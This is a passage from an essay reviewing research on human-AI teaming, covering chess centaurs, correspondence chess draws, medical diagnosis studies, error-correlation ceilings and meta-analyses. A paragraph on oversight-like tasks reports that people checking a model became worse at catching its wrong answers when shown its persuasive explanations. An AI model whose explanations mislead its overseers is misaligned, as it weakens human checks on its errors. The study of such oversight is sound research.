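For 2005 to 2008, Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers alone. If the two groups had been equally good, freestyle teams should have taken about half of the top places. When Regan ranked performances by agreement with Stockfish, the teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. But when he ranked them by either of his two measures of error, the teams took slightly less than half of the top places.

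The measures of error are probably better guides to strength than agreement with Stockfish. A move that differs from Stockfish's may be just as good, and a team that consults several engines might agree with another engine more often without playing any better. The teams came close to the computers that did best on the error measures, which was a good result because the teams had less time. Those computers' games came from matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had between 60 and 90 minutes for a whole game, plus a few seconds per move.

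Regan had used a program called Rybka for an earlier version of the study, but switched to Stockfish because many freestyle teams had played with Rybka's help, which could have biased the results in their favour. One limitation was that Stockfish spent less time on each move than the players did. Regan thinks it could still detect differences in quality, just as a net that misses most particles can still be used to compare how many are in two bodies of water. The study supports the view that the best teams of those years were at least close to the best engines, but it doesn't clearly show synergy.

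### How programs took over the human share

Each of the person's jobs became less useful as engines improved. An engine that searches deeper needs less help with its search, and one that evaluates positions better has fewer known weaknesses for a partner to correct. In 1982 Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko reported that computers were better at tactics and people at positional problems, especially those involving pawn structure. In *Modeling the Centaur* (2025), Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar patterns by comparing a modern neural-network program with one that imitates people. None of the traditional strategic features they examined was much help by itself in deciding which program to trust in a given position.

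Choosing between engines no longer requires a person either. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* that humans had usually contributed this choice rather than chess judgment. He quotes a Wired report on researchers who combined up to ten versions of DeepMind's program AlphaZero, each trained to play differently. If one approach got stuck, the system switched to another. This all-machine team played better than AlphaZero alone and was also better at positions Roger Penrose devised to confuse chess programs.

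### The dispute over correspondence chess

People may still add something to a computer's play when they have more time. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Figures compiled by the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) for the first 32 world championship finals show that draws have become much more common. The last row of the table comes from the ICCF.

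| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 69% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

Players win by playing better even less often than these figures suggest. In the 32nd final, 13 of the 17 decisive results were losses by one player, who played 16 games. In the 33rd, the only ten wins resulted from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, during the event. Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the ten players who benefited shared the title. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, and Tani (2026) reports that all were draws.

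Some chess programmers and enthusiasts conclude that the human players are only passing on their computers' moves. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) joked that the draws were no wonder with 17 copies of Stockfish playing. Another participant thought that players probably did choose some moves of their own, but only after using Stockfish to check that they weren't mistakes.

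The players describe a larger role for humans. The Washington Times (2016) reported that Leonardo Ljubicic, who won the 28th final with four wins and 12 draws, told an interviewer that success depended on having the patience to feed the computer more good ideas than the opponent did. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, denies that the best computers simply prevailed. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he writes that the new opening moves and long manoeuvres in his recent games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed".

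In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards describes two games in which he looked further ahead than the engines could calculate. In the older game, the engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending, because the opponent could set up a blockade. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning ending. In the world final, he made a four-step plan to force Sergey Osipov to advance a pawn. The plan partly worked, but completing it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. Edwards had to try something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

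Edwards thinks that neural-network engines have changed everything, and that long manoeuvres of this kind may be the main hope left for people. One of his two wins in the final came from an opponent's clerical error. His account is good evidence that around 2020 a person could still have ideas that engines missed, but it also shows that such ideas rarely changed a result.

The draw rate alone can't settle the dispute, because draws also become more common when people improve without computers. In the 1886 world championship match, 75% of the games had a winner, but in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches fewer than 25% of the slow games did, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two teams that play almost perfectly will draw whether the people contribute a lot or nothing. A direct test would match teams against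 engines running alone with the same hardware and time. The world finals aren't such a test, because every entrant is a person who may use an engine.

In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at about 98% and describes a trial of a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar. A win counts 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material 3–1, and an equal draw 2–2. The system could show which players gain small advantages, but not whether the person or the computer deserves the credit.

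### A simulated team

Shoresh and Loewenstein studied the partnership without human players. They used Maia, a neural network that learned to imitate people and plays at a rating of about 1,900, and Leela, a network that learned only by playing against itself. Neither network searched ahead. When both picked the same move, the team played it. When they picked different moves, a separate "manager" chose between them.

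The researchers first used a version of Leela that was about as strong as Maia. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine, at its best | 50% |
| Team managed by a network trained on the team's results | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 80% |

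The teams managed by an engine or a trained network showed synergy: they did better than either member alone. The trained network chose better than the engine, although it was not given the moves that Maia and Leela suggested and had little chess knowledge. It had learned in which positions each partner tended to do better. The engine evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela had to play the remaining moves and could not always follow up a clever idea. The same engine would have scored 94% if it had not been limited to its partners' suggestions, so in practice anyone who had it would let it play by itself.

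The oracle played out both suggestions against the actual opponent before it chose. Shoresh and Loewenstein take its score as a sign that much more synergy was possible. But part of the oracle's success must come from foreseeing that opponent's mistakes, so the result probably overstates what a manager could achieve just by knowing its partners well.

The researchers then replaced Leela with three stronger versions and used stronger opponents. The engine and the trained network still achieved some synergy with the weakest of the three, but not with the other two, although the oracle still found moves by Maia that were well worth playing. As the gap in strength grew, Maia's useful suggestions became a small number of important moves among many bad ones, and the engine and the network could not pick them out. A much weaker partner may therefore still suggest some valuable moves, but the team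 benefits only if it can recognize them.

Maia is only a rough substitute for a person. Cramton and Stephen did much of their work by preparing openings, questioning engines and exploring lines for an hour, and Maia does none of these. Real teams might therefore achieve more of the available synergy than these simulated teams did.

### How far chess resembles other work

Chess shows that a machine can surpass every unaided person and still benefit from a human partner for a time. Kasparov thought that matches between people and machines were no longer interesting after 2004 because the machines had become too strong, yet human-computer teams were beating the best machines in 2005. The teams' advantage may have been brief compared with the time machines took to reach the top. According to Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov considered machines better than all but the top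 5% of players by 1977, 20 years before Deep Blue beat him.

Partnerships between people and computers could last longer in other work than in chess, because the rules are less fixed. Setting goals and handling unforeseen situations were two of the main jobs that Licklider gave to people. Chess requires neither, since its rules define the goal and cover every event that can occur in a game, but a hospital or a business requires both. But a person who sets a machine's goal doesn't necessarily improve the way it pursues that goal, so this difference is a better reason to expect people to stay involved than to expect synergy.

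Engines may have made human help unnecessary in chess sooner than AI will in work whose quality is hard to measure, because the result of a game is easy to check. Almost every game near the highest level of chess is also drawn, so even a real human contribution stops affecting the score. Medical research has no such limit in sight, so a human partner who had one good idea a year could still be valuable.

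Human partners could be less useful in other fields than in chess because they would get less practice. Stephen could learn the habits of his engines from 10,000 games, and the network that managed Maia and Leela trained on games from more than 28,000 opening positions. A doctor who works with a diagnostic program might disagree with it a few hundred times in a career, and in many of those cases never find out whether she was right. By the time she had learned when to overrule the program, its makers would probably have replaced it.

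## The conditions under which a human improves on the machine

When a doctor disagrees with a diagnostic program, she has to decide whose answer to keep. If she chooses correctly often enough, the two together will be more accurate than the program alone. Researchers have worked out how often she needs to choose correctly for this to happen.

### Exact definitions of synergy and augmentation

Suppose a person, an AI and the two working as a team answer the same questions, and let *H*, *A* and *T* be the respective shares they get right. Augmentation means that *T* > *H*, and synergy means that *T* is greater than both *H* and *A*.

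Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out limits of this definition. It is relative, so an unskilled person and a poor program can achieve synergy by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. It also ignores how large the improvement is and how much time it took. Nobody can calculate *T* until the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use past synergy to decide whether to trust the program about the patient in front of her.

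### Eight kinds of case

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives each decision a three-digit code for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It applies the code to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The table gives the counts for two of the studies.

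| Code | What happened | Knee MRI | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Doctor and AI were right, and the doctor kept the answer | 947 | 161 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the doctor switched to a wrong answer | 11 | 16 |
| 101 | Doctor rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 45 |
| 100 | Doctor wrongly gave way to the AI | 21 | 5 |
| 011 | Doctor rightly gave way to the AI | 46 | 38 |
| 010 | Doctor wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 9 |
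| 001 | Both were wrong, but the doctor switched to the right answer | 1 | 10 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and the doctor kept the answer | 82 | 4 |
| | Total decisions | 1,548 | 288 |

The team is right in the cases coded 111, 101, 011 and 001. The AI is right in those coded 111, 110, 011 and 010. If we subtract the AI's total from the team's, 111 and 011 cancel, which leaves:

team correct − AI correct = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

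The first bracket is the number of times the person rightly overruled the AI, minus the number of times she wrongly did. The second covers cases where the person and the AI agreed but the final decision went against both. The comparison with the person alone works the same way:

team correct − person correct = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

The team shows synergy if both totals are positive. If it keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree, the second bracket is zero in both equations. Campagner and colleagues prove that the team then shows synergy if and only if the person and the AI are each right more often than wrong in the disagreements where the team takes their side. The overall accuracy of the person and the AI isn't part of these conditions, but it affects how hard they are to meet.

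### Why the knee team failed and the spine team succeeded

In the knee study, the AI was right 1,242 times and the team 1,196 times. The doctors wrongly overruled the AI 238 times and rightly overruled it 202 times, a net loss of 36. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed, which accounts for the difference of 46. The doctors alone had been right 1,181 times, so the AI improved their work slightly, but the team still did worse than the AI alone, which makes this a case of augmentation without synergy.

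In the spine study, the AI was right 224 times, the doctors 227 times and the team 254 times. The doctors overruled the AI rightly 45 times and wrongly 9 times, a net gain of 36 correct decisions. The team lost 6 by changing answers on which the doctors and the AI had agreed, so it finished 30 ahead of the AI. It also finished 27 ahead of the doctors alone, mostly because they accepted the AI's correction 38 times and gave up a correct answer only 5 times.

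The doctors and the AI disagreed about knees 507 times, and the final decision was right in 248 of those cases, no better than chance. They disagreed about spines 97 times, and the final decision was right in 83. The two groups of doctors started with similar accuracy (76% and 79%), as did the two AI systems (80% and 78%), so the teams differed mainly in how well the doctors settled disagreements.

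Three of the seven studies found synergy: those on spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and bowel growths. Only the spine and bowel-growth studies used real AI systems. The other five, including the knee study, used a simulated AI, so they show how doctors respond to advice but may not show how a working program's mistakes compare with the doctors' own.

In all three studies with synergy, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly in the spine study. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than both the doctors and the team. So none of the seven shows people improving on a machine that was better than they were, which is the case that matters most for judging a superior machine. The team came close in a study of inflammation in the small bowel, where it got only 21 fewer decisions right than the AI out of 4,480.

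Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. The knee study doesn't fit that explanation well, because its doctors kept their own answer in 440 of their 507 disagreements with the AI. They overrode some of its correct answers as well as its errors.

### A ceiling on what the person can add

If the team keeps every answer the person and the AI agree on, its gain over the AI is the number of times the person rightly overrules the AI (coded 101) minus the number of times she wrongly overrules it (010). The gain therefore can't exceed the number of cases where she is right and the AI is wrong (101 and 100). There were 223 such cases out of 1,548 for knees (14%) and 50 out of 288 for spines (17%). To gain that much, the doctors would have had to keep their own answer every time they alone were right and never when they alone were wrong.

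Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves more generally that a team of any size that only chooses among its members' answers can never beat a perfect chooser, who picks the best of those answers in every case. Ferrario argues that where individual errors matter, as in medicine, researchers should compare teams with this perfect chooser. Even the spine team fell short of that standard. The doctor, the AI or both were right in 274 cases, but the team was right in only 254.

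A team can exceed the ceiling if it produces answers that neither member gave. If one forecaster expects 90 sales, another expects 120, and the true figure is 100, their average of 105 is closer than either forecast. A yes-or-no question has no answer in between, so the only new answer is one that both members have rejected. The spine doctors chose such an answer 26 times and were right 10 times.

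The ceiling cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so it must fall as the AI approaches perfection. The table assumes that the person is right 80% of the time and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Largest possible gain | Chance that the person is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 points | 50% |
| 90% | 8 points | 31% |
| 95% | 4 points | 17% |
| 99% | 0.8 points | 4% |

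As the AI improves, the person has less to add and finds it harder to add anything. With a 99% accurate AI, she is wrong in about 24 of every 25 disagreements. She needs very strong evidence about a particular case to justify overruling the AI. If she misjudges that evidence even occasionally, she will do more harm than good.

The ceiling on what a person can add doesn't necessarily fall each time the AI improves. A new version might remove only mistakes that people also make, leaving the person just as many to correct. Even a small gain can be valuable, since 0.8 percentage points is 8,000 patients in a million.

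*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model in which people benefit from an AI's information but also misuse it. A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the AI's ability falls within a certain range. If the AI is too strong, the harm from the person's misuse of its information outweighs what her own knowledge adds, and it is best to leave her out. The range narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's.

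### Errors that people and machines share

How high the ceiling is depends on whether the person and the AI get the same cases wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure this by error correlation. Score each case 1 if the person is wrong and 0 if she is right, do the same for the AI, and calculate the correlation *ρ* between the two lists. If both have the same error rate *e*, they are both wrong in *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*) of the cases. Subtracting this from *e* gives the share in which only the AI is wrong:

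ceiling = *e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *ρ*)

If a human and a machine are each wrong 20% of the time, the human can raise the machine's accuracy by at most 16 percentage points when their errors are independent, 8 points when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and zero when they always make their errors on the same cases.

People seem to make more useful partners for an AI than another AI does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as spotting a model's lies or an agent's unsafe plans. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and groups of three people voting on each answer were right 62.5% of the time. The groups were right and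 Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. If their errors had been unrelated, the groups would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of the questions.

Low error correlation makes synergy possible but doesn't guarantee it. The counts above give a correlation between the doctors' errors and the AI's of about 0.04 for knees and 0.01 for spines. Both teams could have gained almost as much as if those errors had been unrelated, but only the spine doctors took advantage of this.

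Guo and colleagues claim to have found the exact error correlation above which no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can produce synergy. The proof is not sound as published. According to the theorem, every such rule does worse than the team's better member above this threshold, but the rule of always following the better member does just as well, which is a contradiction. The formula also gives a threshold of 3.2 for partners who are each 80% accurate, although a correlation can't exceed 1, and the threshold given in the text for the same partners is 0.8. Guo and colleagues say that the formula is exact only for accuracies near 50%, and they leave the full derivations to an extended version. Until somebody repairs the proof, the ceiling is the safer guide. It falls steadily as correlation rises, and for equally accurate partners it reaches zero only when their errors coincide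 completely.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

A team might try to avoid the doctors' difficulty by settling disagreements with a formula, such as averaging the members' probabilities or following whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for turning the members' probabilities into a yes or a no does worse than the least accurate member on some set of cases, unless the rule in effect always follows the same member. They assume that each member is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% chance turn out to be positive.

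In an example adapted from their construction, a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient is ill. The team averages the two estimates and diagnoses illness if the average is above 50%.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Average | Team's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Ill | 80% | 100% | 90% | Right |
| 3 | Healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% | Wrong |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | 70% | Right |
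| 12 | Ill | 100% | 80% | 90% | Right |
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% | Wrong |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% | 70% | Right |

The doctor is calibrated. She gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are ill. She gives another 5 a 40% chance, of whom 2 are ill. The AI is calibrated in the same way. Each alone diagnoses 29 of the 34 patients correctly, but the team gets only 28 right. Following whichever member is more confident also gets 28 right.

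The team fails because calibration shows how far to trust each member separately, but not how to interpret a case where one estimates 80% and the other 40%. In this example, patients with that pair of estimates are always healthy. Someone who had kept records of past cases could learn this and diagnose all 34 patients correctly. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team needs either such knowledge of how its members behave together or some guarantee that their errors are independent. The amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament had this kind of knowledge, because they had learned which positions each of their programs misjudged.

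Under the theorem, a team that follows one member by default can safely switch to the other only when the other is completely certain, and only if that certainty is never misplaced. A hospital could therefore let the AI decide and ask doctors to step in only for obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a doctor may usually be wrong in the cases where she is 95% sure and the AI disagrees. The theorem applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored as right or wrong. If the team instead gives a probability scored by squared error, a simple average of the members' probabilities never does worse than the worse member.

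### Whether a person can always defer

A team of a person and an AI can do worse than the AI alone, even though the person could always accept the AI's answer. Some people argue that this option makes a worse result impossible, but that is true only if the team follows the best policy open to it, and people don't always do so. The knee doctors would have been right 1,242 times if they had accepted every answer from the AI, but they used their own judgment and were right 1,196 times.

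A person who always defers to the AI does exactly as well as it does. To do better, she has to overrule it sometimes, and then she can also do worse, so she needs to know when to defer. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example in which a person does know. A formula may reasonably predict that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, people also see such exceptions where there are none.

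Computers have not been much better at deciding when to defer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions about facts, long texts, science and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the people 49.9%. Only the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so always picking the correct answer when either side had it would have scored 77.8%. The best rule for choosing between the answers based on both sides' confidence scored 69.3%. That is about four more questions out of 952 than the model got alone, which could easily be luck. On questions about deception, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

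Shi and colleagues tried a wider range of methods in 260 configurations. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Some configurations did improve on both, but nobody could have reliably picked them in advance.

Showing people the AI's reasoning can make matters worse. Without help, the groups in Shi and colleagues' study were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation, their accuracy on these questions fell to 20.6%. It rose by 7.3 points on the questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall score hardly changed, but they became much less useful as a check. The share of unsafe plans they recognised also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. The answers appeared in random order,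 with no sign of which was Sonnet's top choice. Yet in a test on spotting lies, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another option was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Sonnet's explanations for its wrong answers were presumably more persuasive. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

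Telling people to trust the machine more would have helped the knee doctors, who deferred too little, but harmed these groups, who deferred too much, so general advice about trust is unlikely to solve the problem. People need signs of when a particular answer is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports experiments in which participants worked with AI systems that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more likely to achieve synergy with the systems whose confidence was more informative, and their gains were larger. Making an AI's confidence more informative can therefore improve the results people get with it, even if its accuracy stays the same.

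Experts may also be better than the public at knowing when to defer to an AI. Xu and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, recruited people online, and few of them would have had specialist knowledge of the questions. The spine doctors were specialists, and they correctly settled 86% of their disagreements with the AI. But the knee doctors were specialists too, so expertise may not be enough.

### When people have nothing left to add

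Genewein and colleagues decided against a definition of superintelligence they call "human obsolescence," under which a system does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. Adding people to such a system would no longer produce synergy on anything that mattered much to its overall score.

A machine could be superior to every person long before it met this definition, which requires that people can no longer improve its results by working with it. The chess programs of 2005 were better than every human player, but people working with them still played better than the programs did alone. People far less capable than a superintelligence might likewise improve its results, and as long as they did, it would not meet the definition.

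It would also be difficult to find out whether a machine meets the definition. The knee team did worse than its AI, even though the doctors had made the right diagnosis in 223 cases that the AI got wrong. The team had no good way to tell when the doctors were right. To show that people were obsolete, a researcher would have to show that even a well-organised group couldn't help.

Genewein and colleagues point out that people who could not improve a system's answers would still have to choose which results were worth having. The medical studies did not measure this contribution, because the aim had already been set as a correct diagnosis and they compared only who came closest to it. A machine might be better than any doctor at predicting how long a patient would live with each treatment, and a second opinion might not improve its predictions. The patient would still have to decide whether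 an extra year of life was worth the side effects. A machine that knew her well might predict her decision too, but its prediction would be right only if it matched what she wanted.

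## What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people worked with an AI system. Most compared the team only with people working unaided, so they could show that the AI improved people's performance (augmentation) but not that the team outperformed both people alone and the AI alone (synergy).

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those 74 papers report 370 results from 106 experiments, many of which had several conditions.

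Some experiments counted correct answers, while others measured the size of errors or the quality of a text. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (team's average − baseline average) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation, and either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better on average, for synergy. If the baseline is an AI that averages 75 points on a test, and the standard deviation is 10, a team that averages 72.7 has a *g* of −0.23. If the scores follow a bell curve, the team's average would be at about the 41st percentile of the AI's scores.

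| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creating tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The average human-AI team did clearly better than a person alone, but worse than the human or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone. The average doesn't reliably predict how a particular team will do, because results varied widely and chance explains only about 2% of the variation.

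In deciding tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a video was fake. In creating tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a summary. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the analysis, describes teams as often better than either member at creative work. But only 34 of the results came from creating tasks, and the confidence interval includes zero, so the teams' apparent advantage could be due to chance. The difference between creating and deciding tasks is more reliable.

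Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI, since it often combines parts that need insight with routine parts the AI can do. In most of the experiments on decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person usually made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. These showed some synergy on average (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) includes zero.

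### Which partner was stronger

The performance of human-AI teams depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people saw an AI's prediction before they gave a final answer. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone got 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds right. With the AI's help, they got 69% of the reviews right, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds, which was better than either alone.

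Both teams could have done better than the AI alone. If the person's errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. But when only one was right, it would have been the person about 31% of the time for reviews and 61% for birds. A person who trusted her own judgment over the AI's equally often in both tasks would therefore make the team less accurate than the AI on reviews and more accurate on birds.

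Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, gives a different explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. He says that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but the results can be explained without it. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. People who rely too much on their own judgment lose little when they are better than the AI at the task and a lot when they are worse, so the same habit could produce gains in one group of experiments and losses in the other. Experiments that gave the AI the final say could help separate the two explanations.

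The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the team is compared with that higher score. This bias is largest in small experiments and is unlikely to explain a loss of half a standard deviation.

A machine that was superior to people in general would be better than a person at most tasks. On the evidence up to 2023, adding a person to a machine that is better at the task usually makes the results worse, at least if the person makes the final decision.

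### Whether newer AI changed the result

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were built for a single task and could not hold a conversation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Almost none of the 420 papers they found had been in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the second figure is −0.20.

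So the change from specialised programs to language models did not produce synergy on average. The estimate uses 171 results from the 54 experiments that measured the AI alone, only about one in eight of the total. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and review takes long enough that few of the experiments can have used the best models of late 2026.

Teams showed more synergy when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This fits the idea that having both answer the same question and then choosing between the answers is a poor way to combine their abilities. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

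AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system checked another 30. The second system agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the papers it checked. These checks are reassuring, but they covered few papers, and two AI systems can make the same mistake.

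### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the poor average result is partly due to how researchers design experiments. They reexamined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, each participant came for one session, had no practice, and judged about 30 cases without finding out which answers were right, so they couldn't learn when the AI was reliable.

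Ten of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answers. In these conditions, the estimated synergy was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in conditions without feedback, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers:

| AI explained its answers, and participants… | Results | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
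| did not learn the right answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| learned the right answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as seems to have happened in the groups that Shi and colleagues tested. Feedback can help people discover which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. Berger and colleagues' evidence for this is only a correlation, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. If Berger and colleagues are right, synergy should be easiest in work where people soon learn the outcome.

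### A team that beat both of its members

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the better evidence for synergy between humans and a language model. Sixty-nine participants in a classroom played a game in which they managed a shop's stock, deciding in each period how much of a product to order. Unsold stock cost money to store, the shop lost customers who found the shelf empty, and deliveries could come late or not at all.

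A standard algorithm recommended an order based on past sales. In some versions of the game, a language model received this recommendation, along with the date and a description of the product, and could override it. Each participant managed three products, one in each of the three arrangements that involved a person. The scores are profits on a common scale.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
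| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Language model, with the algorithm's advice and guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, with advice from the language model and the algorithm | 0.534 |

When people had the language model's advice and the final say, they scored 10.2% higher than the better of the person and the model working separately. The "person alone" still had the algorithm's help, which made this a stronger baseline than an unaided person.

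People mostly helped by noticing things the model sometimes missed. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit and recommended ordering too little. The model did not always detect this, and participants ordered more than it recommended. They also ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. The model could do the same kind of reasoning, so people added a second, partly independent attempt at it.

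The average score of human-AI teams can rise even if no team does better than its better member, because weak players may copy the model while strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues therefore compared the teams with a stricter baseline, which gives each person their own unaided score or the model's, whichever is higher. Against this baseline, the gains on the three products were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022, and only the first was clearly different from zero. They average about 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the main result. So more than half of the main gain could have come from players who were better than the model ignoring it.

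Some participants did gain by the stricter standard. Suppose 70% of people would score below 0.5 if each received the better of their own score and the model's, but only 40% score below 0.5 when working with the model. Working with the model must then have raised at least 30% of people to 0.5 or higher. Using this method, Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people gained on the three products, respectively. The average change on the second product was slightly negative, so other people must have lost by working with the model.

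How people worked with the model mattered as much as who took part. People who could only give it general guidance every four periods did not improve its score, but people who saw each recommendation and the reasons for it improved the score considerably. Baek and colleagues think more frequent guidance might have narrowed the difference.

The experiment covered three products and one group of players. The models in the wider study, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, were also small. A stronger model might notice every lost order, leaving people less to correct.

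### Medicine, research and general questions

Evidence from medicine is less encouraging and less precise. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised experiment in which some physicians had an AI assistant during simulated consultations. The odds that an assisted physician succeeded were 1.24 times the odds for the AI alone, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 3.44. If the AI were right 80% of the time, that interval would correspond to assisted physicians being right between 64% and 93% of the time. The experiment was too small to show whether assisted physicians did better or worse than the AI alone.

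*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT IDE, 2025) says that researcher Alex Moehring also reported disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

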